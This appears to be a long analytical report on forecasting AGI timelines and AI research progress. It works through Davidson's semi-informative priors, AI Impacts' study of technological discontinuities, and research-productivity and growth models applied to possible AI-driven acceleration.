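Growth in the size of these fields would have been little help in forecasting their progress. Physicists published almost a hundred papers on fission within a year of its discovery, and the crowds that superconductivity drew in 1987 and the oncogene grants of the 1980s looked just as promising. Yet molecular biology produced knowledge steadily for decades, fission produced a sudden breakthrough, and superconductivity at ordinary pressure advanced in a burst and then slowed for a long time. Better evidence existed at the time, although it is easier to identify now that the outcomes are known.

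| Case | Evidence available early | When |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | The same tools worked on many organisms and many questions | By about 1980 |
| Fission | Each fission released more than one neutron | 1939 |
| Fusion | Machines were far below the conditions a reactor needed | From late 1955 |
| Superconductivity | Every new record came from one family of materials, and no theory pointed to another | By about 1990 |

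For fission and fusion, the decisive evidence was a calculation of the distance to the goal, which is possible only when theory defines the goal in measurable terms. AI developers can predict a larger model's error from scaling laws, but they don't know how low the error must be for a system to replace a human researcher. This puts them between Szilard in 1933, who had the idea of a chain reaction but no way to calculate how far he was from one, and Fermi in 1941, who could estimate the distance from measurements on a small pile.

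A forecaster can also look at how widely the new methods work, which requires no calculation. Neural networks have succeeded with images, speech, protein structures, software and mathematics, a breadth similar to that of molecular biologists' tools by 1980. But nearly all the leading systems belong to one family of methods, as the record superconductors did. The breadth seems the stronger sign, because copper oxides only ever did one job. Even so, it supports a forecast of continued discoveries more than a forecast of AGI. A better test would be to check each year where the gains came from. Sustained progress is more likely if developers keep finding new kinds of improvement, as biologists did with cloning, sequencing and PCR. If the gains come increasingly from small variations on one recipe, superconductivity after 1993 is the more worrying precedent.

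## Turning past cases into probabilities

A forecast about AI based on a single analogy depends on the case chosen, since fission suggests a sudden breakthrough and fusion suggests decades of delay. Two projects have tried to reduce this dependence by counting outcomes across many past cases. One estimates the chance that AGI arrives by a given year, and the other measures how often technologies have improved in sudden jumps.

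### A starting probability for AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched the field of AI. Since then this person has learned only how much time, research and computing people have put into AI, and that no one has yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He asks what probability the person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036. The answer is a prior, meaning a probability held before looking at some further body of evidence.

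Davidson begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of N days, the rule puts the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if you had also seen one earlier day with a sunrise and one without. Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial that might have produced AGI. After 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20 percent chance over the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036.

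That answer is too high because the rule starts from an absurdly high probability. In 1956 it would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI within one year and 91 percent within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those figures, and updating on the failures since then only partly corrects the error.

#### The formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, p, which he calls the first-trial probability. If p is 1/300, the forecaster starts as if 300 imaginary years had contained one success and 299 failures. Each real failure adds a year to the total, so after 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1/364, then 1/365, and so on. The chance that every year from 2021 to 2036 fails is

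363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of success is therefore 16/379, or 4.2 percent. In general, after m failed years, the chance of success within the next n years is

n / (1/p − 1 + m + n)

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table uses 1956 as the start year. In its last column, m is 70, because AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, and n is 10.

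| First-year chance, p | AGI within the first 100 years | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The figures in the last column are lower mainly because fewer years remain. With p at 1/300, six more failures reduce the chance for the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370.

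A very low probability of AGI in the next decade has to come mostly from a belief that AGI would have looked centuries away even in 1956, not from the common argument that researchers have tried for seventy years and failed. Seventy failures lower a starting probability of 1/2 to 1/72, but they have little effect on a starting probability of 1/300, which already implied a long wait. The failures do limit optimism, because even with p at 1/2, the formula gives only 12 percent for 2027–2036.

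#### Choosing the first number

Davidson takes p from four reference classes, and he considers the evidence from all of them fairly weak.

The most relevant, in his view, is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. With this formula, the chance of success reaches 50 percent after 1/p − 1 years, so a median of 75 years would imply a p of 1/76. But the list is made up of successes. To allow for that, Davidson's conservative estimate is 1/300, which corresponds to a 25 percent chance within a century. His optimistic estimate is 1/50. (The 18-year median from Snodin and Kinniment is no help here, because it measures the time until a field was established, not until it reached its goal.)

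Notable mathematical conjectures provide the best data. AI Impacts found that an open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year. At that rate, half of all conjectures would still be open after about 118 years. The rate predates the recent wave of solutions by AI. Davidson gives this class the least weight because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like developing AGI.

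The other two classes set upper limits on p. Technologies that transform work and society are very rare, and Davidson calculates that if there have been only two in history, p should be below 1/130. He also considers applying the same method to other potentially transformative technologies. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten, and he expects fewer than one of these to arrive every twenty years, which suggests a p below 1/100.

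Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess. The result still depends heavily on his judgment, because he had to choose the four classes and decide how much weight to give each. But this method improves on a single analogy because readers can see those choices and work out how they affect the forecast. For example, moving from the low end of his range to the high end multiplies the probability for 2021–2036 by six.

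The start date matters less. With p at 1/300, the chance for 2021–2036 rises only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent if the count begins in 2000, roughly when a very large project could first afford computing power comparable to the brain's. If the count begins in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, the chance falls to 3.1 percent. Davidson counts the whole period before 1956 as about 139 modern years because technology advanced so slowly for most of it.

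#### Is a "first trial" meaningful?

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong forum guide to Davidson's method, called the prior "useless." They doubted that there is a clear first trial, or that it would have a sensible probability related to the success of later trials.

A forecaster can answer part of this objection by ignoring the first year, deciding how likely AGI seemed within the first century, and working backward to p. Dividing the century into months instead of years then makes almost no difference. The forecast's shape is harder to defend, because the formula makes AGI most likely to arrive in the first year of research, and no one thinks it was more likely in 1957 than in 1990.

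Davidson tested how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several independent breakthroughs. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25 percent and recalculated the chance for 2021–2036, which rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two breakthroughs and 6.9 percent with a hundred. The unrealistic shape therefore changes the answer by less than a factor of two, which is much less than the uncertainty about p.

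### Counting research and computing instead of years

This formula counts every calendar year the same, whether a few dozen people or many thousands worked on AI that year. Davidson's second version instead treats each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years as a trial. A field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more.

He takes 4.3 percent a year, the growth in American research between 1930 and 2014, as normal for a research field. For AI he uses 11 percent, based on counts of papers. At that rate AI accumulates trials about 2.5 times as fast as a normal field, so its 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 and the next sixteen count as about 40. With p at 1/300, the formula gives

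40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8 percent

This is about double the original 4.2 percent. The same calculation for 2027–2036 gives 5 percent. Douglas and Verstyuk found a long-run growth rate of 7 percent a year for papers. If AI research has grown only that fast, the figure for 2021–2036 is 6 percent. In either case, the number of papers is a questionable substitute for the number of researchers.

In a third version, each 1 percent increase in the computing used for the largest training run is a trial. To compare computing with research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing required to reach a fixed score on ImageNet 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research on AI roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing.

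He also had to forecast computing to 2036. He assumed that its price would fall 100-fold and that the most expensive training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3. The lower spending figure gives a probability of 7 percent, and the higher gives 13 percent. Including estimates based on the computing done by human brains and by evolution raises his central estimate for this version to 15 percent.

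Training runs had reached about $100 million by 2024, so the cheaper scenario is out of date. Dropping it doesn't simply raise the forecast, because the runs already completed now count as failures. The forecast for the next decade depends mainly on how much further spending can rise.

#### The published estimate

To combine the versions, Davidson gives 30 percent of the initial weight to each and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight of any version that implied AGI was likely by 2020. The resulting probability of AGI is about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

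His range for 2036 runs from 1 to 18 percent. The low end uses a p of 1/1000, leaves out the computing version and gives 20 percent weight to AGI being impossible. The high end uses a p of 1/100, mostly starts the count late and assumes a training run will cost $100 billion. The range is wide because each end combines several extreme choices, and it is not a statistical confidence interval.

Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent. The lower figure is the better one to quote now, although it still relies on his 2021 expectations about research and computing.

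### The prior and the forecasts of late 2026

Recent forecasts are far higher. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about how soon AI will surpass every human expert. Erdil puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that achieves this within about three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

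The table compares these forecasts with the chance of AGI that Davidson's basic formula gives for the same period, using p = 1/300 and 70 failures.

| Forecaster | Event and period | Forecast | Formula's chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AGI within three years | Expected | 0.8% |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% | 0.5% |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | 10–20% | 0.5% |
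| Erdil | Full automation by 2040 | 50% | 3.7% |

The events differ, because surpassing every expert is harder than reaching AGI. Adjusting for this would widen the gap between the two columns.

Davidson deliberately left out the evidence that these forecasters rely on. His imaginary person has never seen an AI system or a graph of its progress. The way to add such evidence is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

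odds afterward = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if AGI is coming by the date ÷ its probability if AGI is not)

For 2040 the prior odds are 14 to 369, or about 1 to 26. To reach Erdil's even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is 26 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2040 as if it does not. This calculation treats full automation and AGI as the same event, which is only roughly right.

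In 2021 Davidson thought the state of AI should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, since systems were not close to people at tasks such as writing a novel or doing scientific research. A person leaving isolation now would find systems that write software and prove theorems. These abilities would probably be much less common in worlds where AGI is still a century away, so a factor of 26 doesn't seem excessive for this evidence. But nobody has measured that factor, and impressive systems would also exist in a world where progress was about to stall.

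Recent forecasting errors also support an upward revision. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The public, experienced forecasters and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Applying the same correction to Hassabis's three-year forecast would extend it to as many as nine years, but errors in six-month predictions may be a poor guide to the date of AGI.

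Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems with a fixed amount of computing power could keep improving AI research. Davidson's prior can't settle this, because it is based on a count of past failures, which contains almost no information about it. The prior is more useful for showing how much of each forecast depends on arguments about such questions.

### How often technology jumps

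A date for AGI leaves open whether AI will reach that level gradually or suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) uses the history of other technologies as a baseline for this question. A sudden jump would give people less time to prepare and make forecasts based on steady trends unreliable.

AI Impacts measures a jump, or discontinuity, in years of earlier progress:

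size of jump = (new record − old record) / past yearly progress − years since the old record

The superconductor YBCO, for example, raised the temperature record for superconductivity by 58 kelvins, equal to about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvins a year. Subtracting the one year that had passed since the last record leaves a jump of 140 years. Because of that subtraction, a technology that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once does not count as having jumped.

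*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends (38 in the project's summary figures) and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. A jump is "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It is "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

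| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
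| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The size of a jump depends heavily on what researchers measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful by weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

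How far a past case was ahead of its trend depends on the curve that researchers extend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships, which AI Impacts used to estimate the earlier trend, had been growing along an even steeper curve. If that curve is the right one, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

#### What Grace infers for AI

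About 32 percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. Grace concludes that such jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She gives two figures that have very different implications for AI. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any given year, or about 1 percent in a decade. But these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend, because each one was so large.

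The first rate is relevant to whether a particular measure of AI will jump in the next ten years. The second is more relevant to whether AI will reach a given level, such as human ability, through a jump. AI has recently improved a lot each year, so a rate per year taken from slow-moving technologies could be too low for it. Grace offers these figures as a baseline to adjust, not as a probability for AGI.

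She also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump in AI would therefore be some reason to expect more fast progress, although Grace says this pattern needs checking. One reason not to rely on it is that after pyramid heights rose rapidly for about a century, no one built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

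#### Objections to using the count

The sample was not random. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps from Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a public bounty, and searched online for images of graphs with abrupt changes. Its researchers had examined about fifty of the suggestions only partly or not at all. Because they were looking for jumps, the 32 percent is best read as an upper limit for similar technologies. The limit is loose because they studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

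A second difficulty is deciding which of the trends AI resembles. The 16 that tracked features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged two large jumps each, counting those that were not robust, while the other 22 averaged 0.3. People build ships to carry cargo or passengers and seldom care about size for its own sake, so one unusual project can break the record by a wide margin. AI developers compete directly on the scores that forecasters track, which may make progress on them smoother. Grace raised this possibility but did not test it.

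Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess ratings rose very steadily between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition, which covered just two years. This is weak evidence of smooth progress in AI, but AlexNet shows that a system can change a field's direction without a large jump in the field's scores.

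Steady progress on one measure can also cause a jump on another. Airplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one crossed in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Anyone tracking the range and speed of airplanes could have predicted this jump. Similarly, an AI system that can do most of a researcher's job may save a company little until it can do the rest, so its effect on the pace of research could come abruptly even if its scores rose smoothly.

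Measuring jumps in years creates a further problem for a field that moves as fast as AI. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump multiplies it by about 145,000, turning a one-hour task into one that would take a person about seventy working years. A jump from one-hour tasks to month-long ones would transform many companies, but it equals only a little over four years of progress. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate discontinuity.

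## What other fields show about the returns to research effort

One version of Davidson's calculation gives AI the same chance of success for every 1 percent added to its total research. That assumes something about how much progress extra research brings, which economists call the returns to research effort. AI companies can't keep adding people, money and computing power at their recent pace for long, so a forecast for the 2030s depends heavily on how much of AI's progress came from those additions. Other fields have decades of data on the returns to research effort.

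### More researchers for the same rate of progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. They defined

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

and calculated it for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the American economy. The effective number is research spending divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. It is roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired, and it allows for differences in talent as far as pay reflects them.

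The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The multiple depends on whose research is counted. It is 8 under the narrowest definition for the whole industry and 347 for Intel alone, which did very little research in 1971.

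Most of the other cases look similar. These figures are from the version that Bloom and colleagues circulated in 2017:

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
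| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

Spending on a single disease is hard to isolate, so Bloom and colleagues measured research effort on heart disease by the number of published clinical trials. A forecaster who instead counts papers as progress may mistake rising effort for rising results.

Ideas may become easier to find for a while. The years of life saved per cancer publication, for example, rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before declining. But research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the companies in the study. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund extends the finding beyond the United States.

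Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the word "harder," because it depends on measuring progress in percentages. A chip had about three million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, so each researcher added far more transistors a year, but a much smaller percentage. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title might refer to exponential growth instead of ideas. *Draft for comment* adds that even if ideas are getting harder to find, that does not by itself imply stagnation. Chips, for example, improved quickly throughout the period. For AI, percentages are usually the right measure, because forecasters extrapolate doublings.

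### Crowding in large fields

Research may become less productive because people find the easy ideas first, or because too many people are working at once. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of overcrowding in citations. Their data cover ten broad fields in science, medicine, engineering and mathematics, according to Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021).

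Chu and Evans compared the number of papers in each subject and year with two measures of how entrenched the leading work was. The first, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper receives them all. The second is the correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in different years, which is 1 if the order does not change.

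When a field published many papers a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well cited, and the list of most-cited papers changed little. New papers seldom became highly cited, and those that did had not gained attention gradually. New papers were also less likely to disrupt existing work. The proposed explanation is that researchers with too many papers to read stop judging each one on its merits and compare it with what they already know. If so, adding researchers to a large field could slow discovery.

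The data don't show whether a field's size causes its leading papers to become entrenched. Chu and Evans concede in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that the passage of time might explain both the growth and the entrenchment. A small field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one, and then grow because of it. In that case, the unchanging list of leading papers would be a sign of success.

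Crowding may also slow progress less in AI than in other large fields. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) suggests that new tools can still spread quickly if a small laboratory can check that they work, and it gives deep learning as an example. AlexNet won over the field in 2012 without years of citations because anyone could see its score. This protection is weaker for ideas that researchers can test only with a very expensive training run.

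### A model of research and growth

Economists combine the two kinds of diminishing returns in one equation:

growth rate of A = α · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip.
- R is research effort, such as the effective number of researchers.
- α is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling them multiplies the growth rate by only 2^0.75, or about 1.7.
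- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth that the same researchers can produce.

The growth rate of A stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. Write g_R for the growth rate of research effort and g_A for that of the technology. Then R^λ grows at the rate λ · g_R and A^β at the rate β · g_A. Setting these equal gives

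g_A = (λ/β) · g_R

For the American economy since 1930, one set of estimates is λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by (0.75/2.4) × 4, or 1.25 percent a year. For chips, Bloom and colleagues assume λ is 1 and find β is only 0.2. If research effort grows by 7 percent a year, the number of transistors on a chip then grows by 35 percent a year.

These values show why a sharp fall in research productivity can be a sign of rapid progress. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips improved much faster. Ideas about chips became only slightly harder to find with each doubling of the technology, but the industry went through so many doublings that research productivity fell steeply overall.

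The value of λ is less certain than the growth rates, because crowding and ideas getting harder to find both appear in the data as falling research productivity. Forecasters who need only the ratio λ/β don't have to separate the two effects, since the ratio equals g_A/g_R when growth is steady.

### What changes if AI does the research

In every case so far, people did the research, and better chips or corn did not turn into more researchers. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Let A be the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation, and absorbing the constants, gives

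growth rate of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows, although it may be rapid for a while.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the model allows infinitely many doublings within eight months, which no physical system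 could achieve. The number of papers needed rises by a factor of 2^β with each doubling, so β is about 1.6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, with λ equal to 1 in both.

A feedback loop alone isn't enough to make progress accelerate. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, presumably saved time for the people designing the next copier, but the effect was tiny. The equation assumes that doubling A doubles the whole research workforce, whereas a tool that helps with a small part of the work has a much smaller effect.

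For chips, the ratio λ/β was about 5, well above the threshold of 1, yet progress did not accelerate without limit. Better chips helped engineers design chips but did not replace the engineers, so research effort grew by 7 percent a year instead of 35 percent.

### Estimates for AI software

Under steady growth, λ/β equals g_A/g_R, so Eth and Davidson could estimate it from research done by people. Their r, which corresponds to λ/β, is the number of times software doubled for each doubling of the total research put into it. Acceleration requires r to be above 1.

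Most of their evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

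Eth and Davidson produced the last figure themselves. The median family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. They advise treating their figure with particular caution.

Eth and Davidson give image recognition the most weight among Epoch AI's five areas, but the range for r in that area includes values below 1. The estimate also measures the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running the system. They then adjust upward, perhaps by a factor of two, for improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools. They allow up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess is that r was between 1 and 4 in March 2025. Much of that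 range comes from their judgment about the adjustments rather than from the data.

The biggest problem with these estimates is that computing power grew throughout the period. Researchers had more chips for experiments every year and could try ideas that worked only at larger scales. If the extra chips produced much of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and progress would slow once AI researchers had to share a fixed supply of chips. Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason.

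They don't lower it further because better software also reduces the computing that experiments need, and researchers can learn about large systems from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. Another obstacle is that each new generation might take months to train. But if software became 30 times as efficient, a company could give its next system the equivalent of ten times as much computing and still train it in a third of the time.

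The pace of software progress depends heavily on r. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, and software improves about 30-fold in ten months. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37 percent less time than the one before, and the fifth takes about five days. Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware includes 0.7 but not 3. It also includes 1, the value above which progress accelerates, so their evidence makes acceleration plausible but doesn't show that it is more likely than not.

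### A century of progress in a decade

Technology as a whole could progress very fast even without an r above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade just by adding an enormous amount of research effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. AI's total research effort grows much faster, because developers train better systems, make them cheaper to run and buy more chips to run them on. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that better training allows about ten times as many copies of a system of fixed ability each year, and that new chips allow 2.5 times as many, which together give 25-fold growth. While AI does little research, its growth hardly affects the combined research effort of humans and AI. Once AI can contribute as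 much as all human researchers combined, the combined effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

The growth equation then shows how much effort a century in a decade would take. At present, effort growing by 4 percent a year gives technological growth of 1.25 percent. Progress ten times as fast means 12.5 percent, which requires two changes:

1. Effort must jump at the start. With λ at 0.75, multiplying the growth rate by ten takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 22, times as much effort.
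2. Effort must then grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the usual rate, to offset ideas getting harder to find. Over ten years this multiplies it by about 29.

Multiplying the two gives a roughly 600-fold rise. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. According to the equation, that increase would produce more than 300 years of progress.

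That large margin leaves room for big errors in the growth rate of AI effort, but much less room for a change in the equation. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which technological growth rises with the logarithm of effort, as it might if AI systems quickly ran out of useful work to do in parallel. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises technological growth from 1.5 to about 20 percent a year, only a little above the 15 percent they need, and that is before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear under this version. No one has data on a ten-million-fold rise in research effort, so the choice of curve matters more than any historical estimate of λ.

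According to one published reply, the comparison between 4 percent and 25-fold is uneven because it counts every gain in computing and software for AI researchers but leaves out human researchers' better tools. The reply also objects that the sources of AI's growth depend on one another, since companies would probably buy fewer chips if software stopped improving, and that the evidence on returns comes from narrow tasks, with only ten years of data for image recognition and four for learning by trial and error. Its author knew of no case in which language models had greatly sped up science. AI systems have since solved major problems in mathematics, so that part of the reply is out of date, but the objections to the growth comparison still stand.

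In response, one of the pair put the chance of a software-only explosion at perhaps 40 percent and agreed that slow tasks can hold up fast ones. If AI did a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, the researcher would get only about 25 percent more done in a day.

### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models research as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result. How much a slow task holds back the rest depends on how the tasks combine. In his main example, overall output is the harmonic mean of the output on each task.

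Take a project with two equally important tasks, designing experiments and running them. If the speeds are a and b, the overall speed is

2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

When design and experiments both run at speed 1, the overall speed is 1. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the overall speed is 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. Making design a hundred times as fast raises it to 1.98, and no improvement in design can raise it above 2, because the experiments still take as long as before.

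A laboratory can do better than this by moving money from the fast task to the slow one. Jones allows for that and assumes that machines now account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do but took over no new ones, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Eliminating the time those tasks take would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5, and spending the savings on people would multiply that by another 1.5.

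Taking over more of the human tasks makes a much larger difference. The table gives the limit on the speed-up when machines become infinitely good at everything they do:

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times |
| 80 percent | 56 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |

To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks humans do, however intelligent it was. If it took over 80 percent of them, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as before. The table also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that telescopes, laboratory equipment and buildings improve as much as AI does.

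The harmonic mean has some empirical support. Jones cites an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated how strongly inputs limit one another in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the estimate for the median field was close to the harmonic mean. That study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. Jones also notes that a computer can run regressions in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced correspondingly faster.

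Jones disagrees most directly with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how progress in different fields combines. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computing could make up for slow ones in medicine. Jones expects slow areas to limit the economy just as slow tasks limit a project. A cure for cancer, for instance, would add less to human life if heart disease and dementia remained. Which view is right depends partly on whether a forecaster defines progress as new ideas or as improvements in people's lives, since a century's worth of new ideas could arrive without improving lives as much as a century normally would.

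Jones names pure mathematics and software design as areas where the work may consist almost entirely of thinking and very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. This is only partly true of AI research, because its researchers also need chips for experiments. In the growth equation, a shortage of chips would make λ fall as the number of AI researchers grew. Acceleration could then end even if λ exceeded β at the start. It would last longer if AI researchers reduced the computing power needed per experiment as fast as they thought of new experiments.

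### Two readings of the history

On one reading, AI is another fast-growing field whose progress depends on inputs whose growth has to slow. As a rough guide, the equation implies that if research effort stops growing, technological growth falls to half its former rate after 1/(λ · g_R) years, where g_R is the rate at which effort had been growing. With λ equal to 1 and the number of researchers growing by 7 percent a year, as the number of AI papers has over the long run, that takes about 14 years. But the computing used to train leading systems has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If computing is the input that matters, the formula gives eight months.

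MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stopped them, which would take about six years at the recent pace. If so, a slowdown would probably come in the early 2030s, and it could be abrupt. AI systems would still improve each year, but more slowly.

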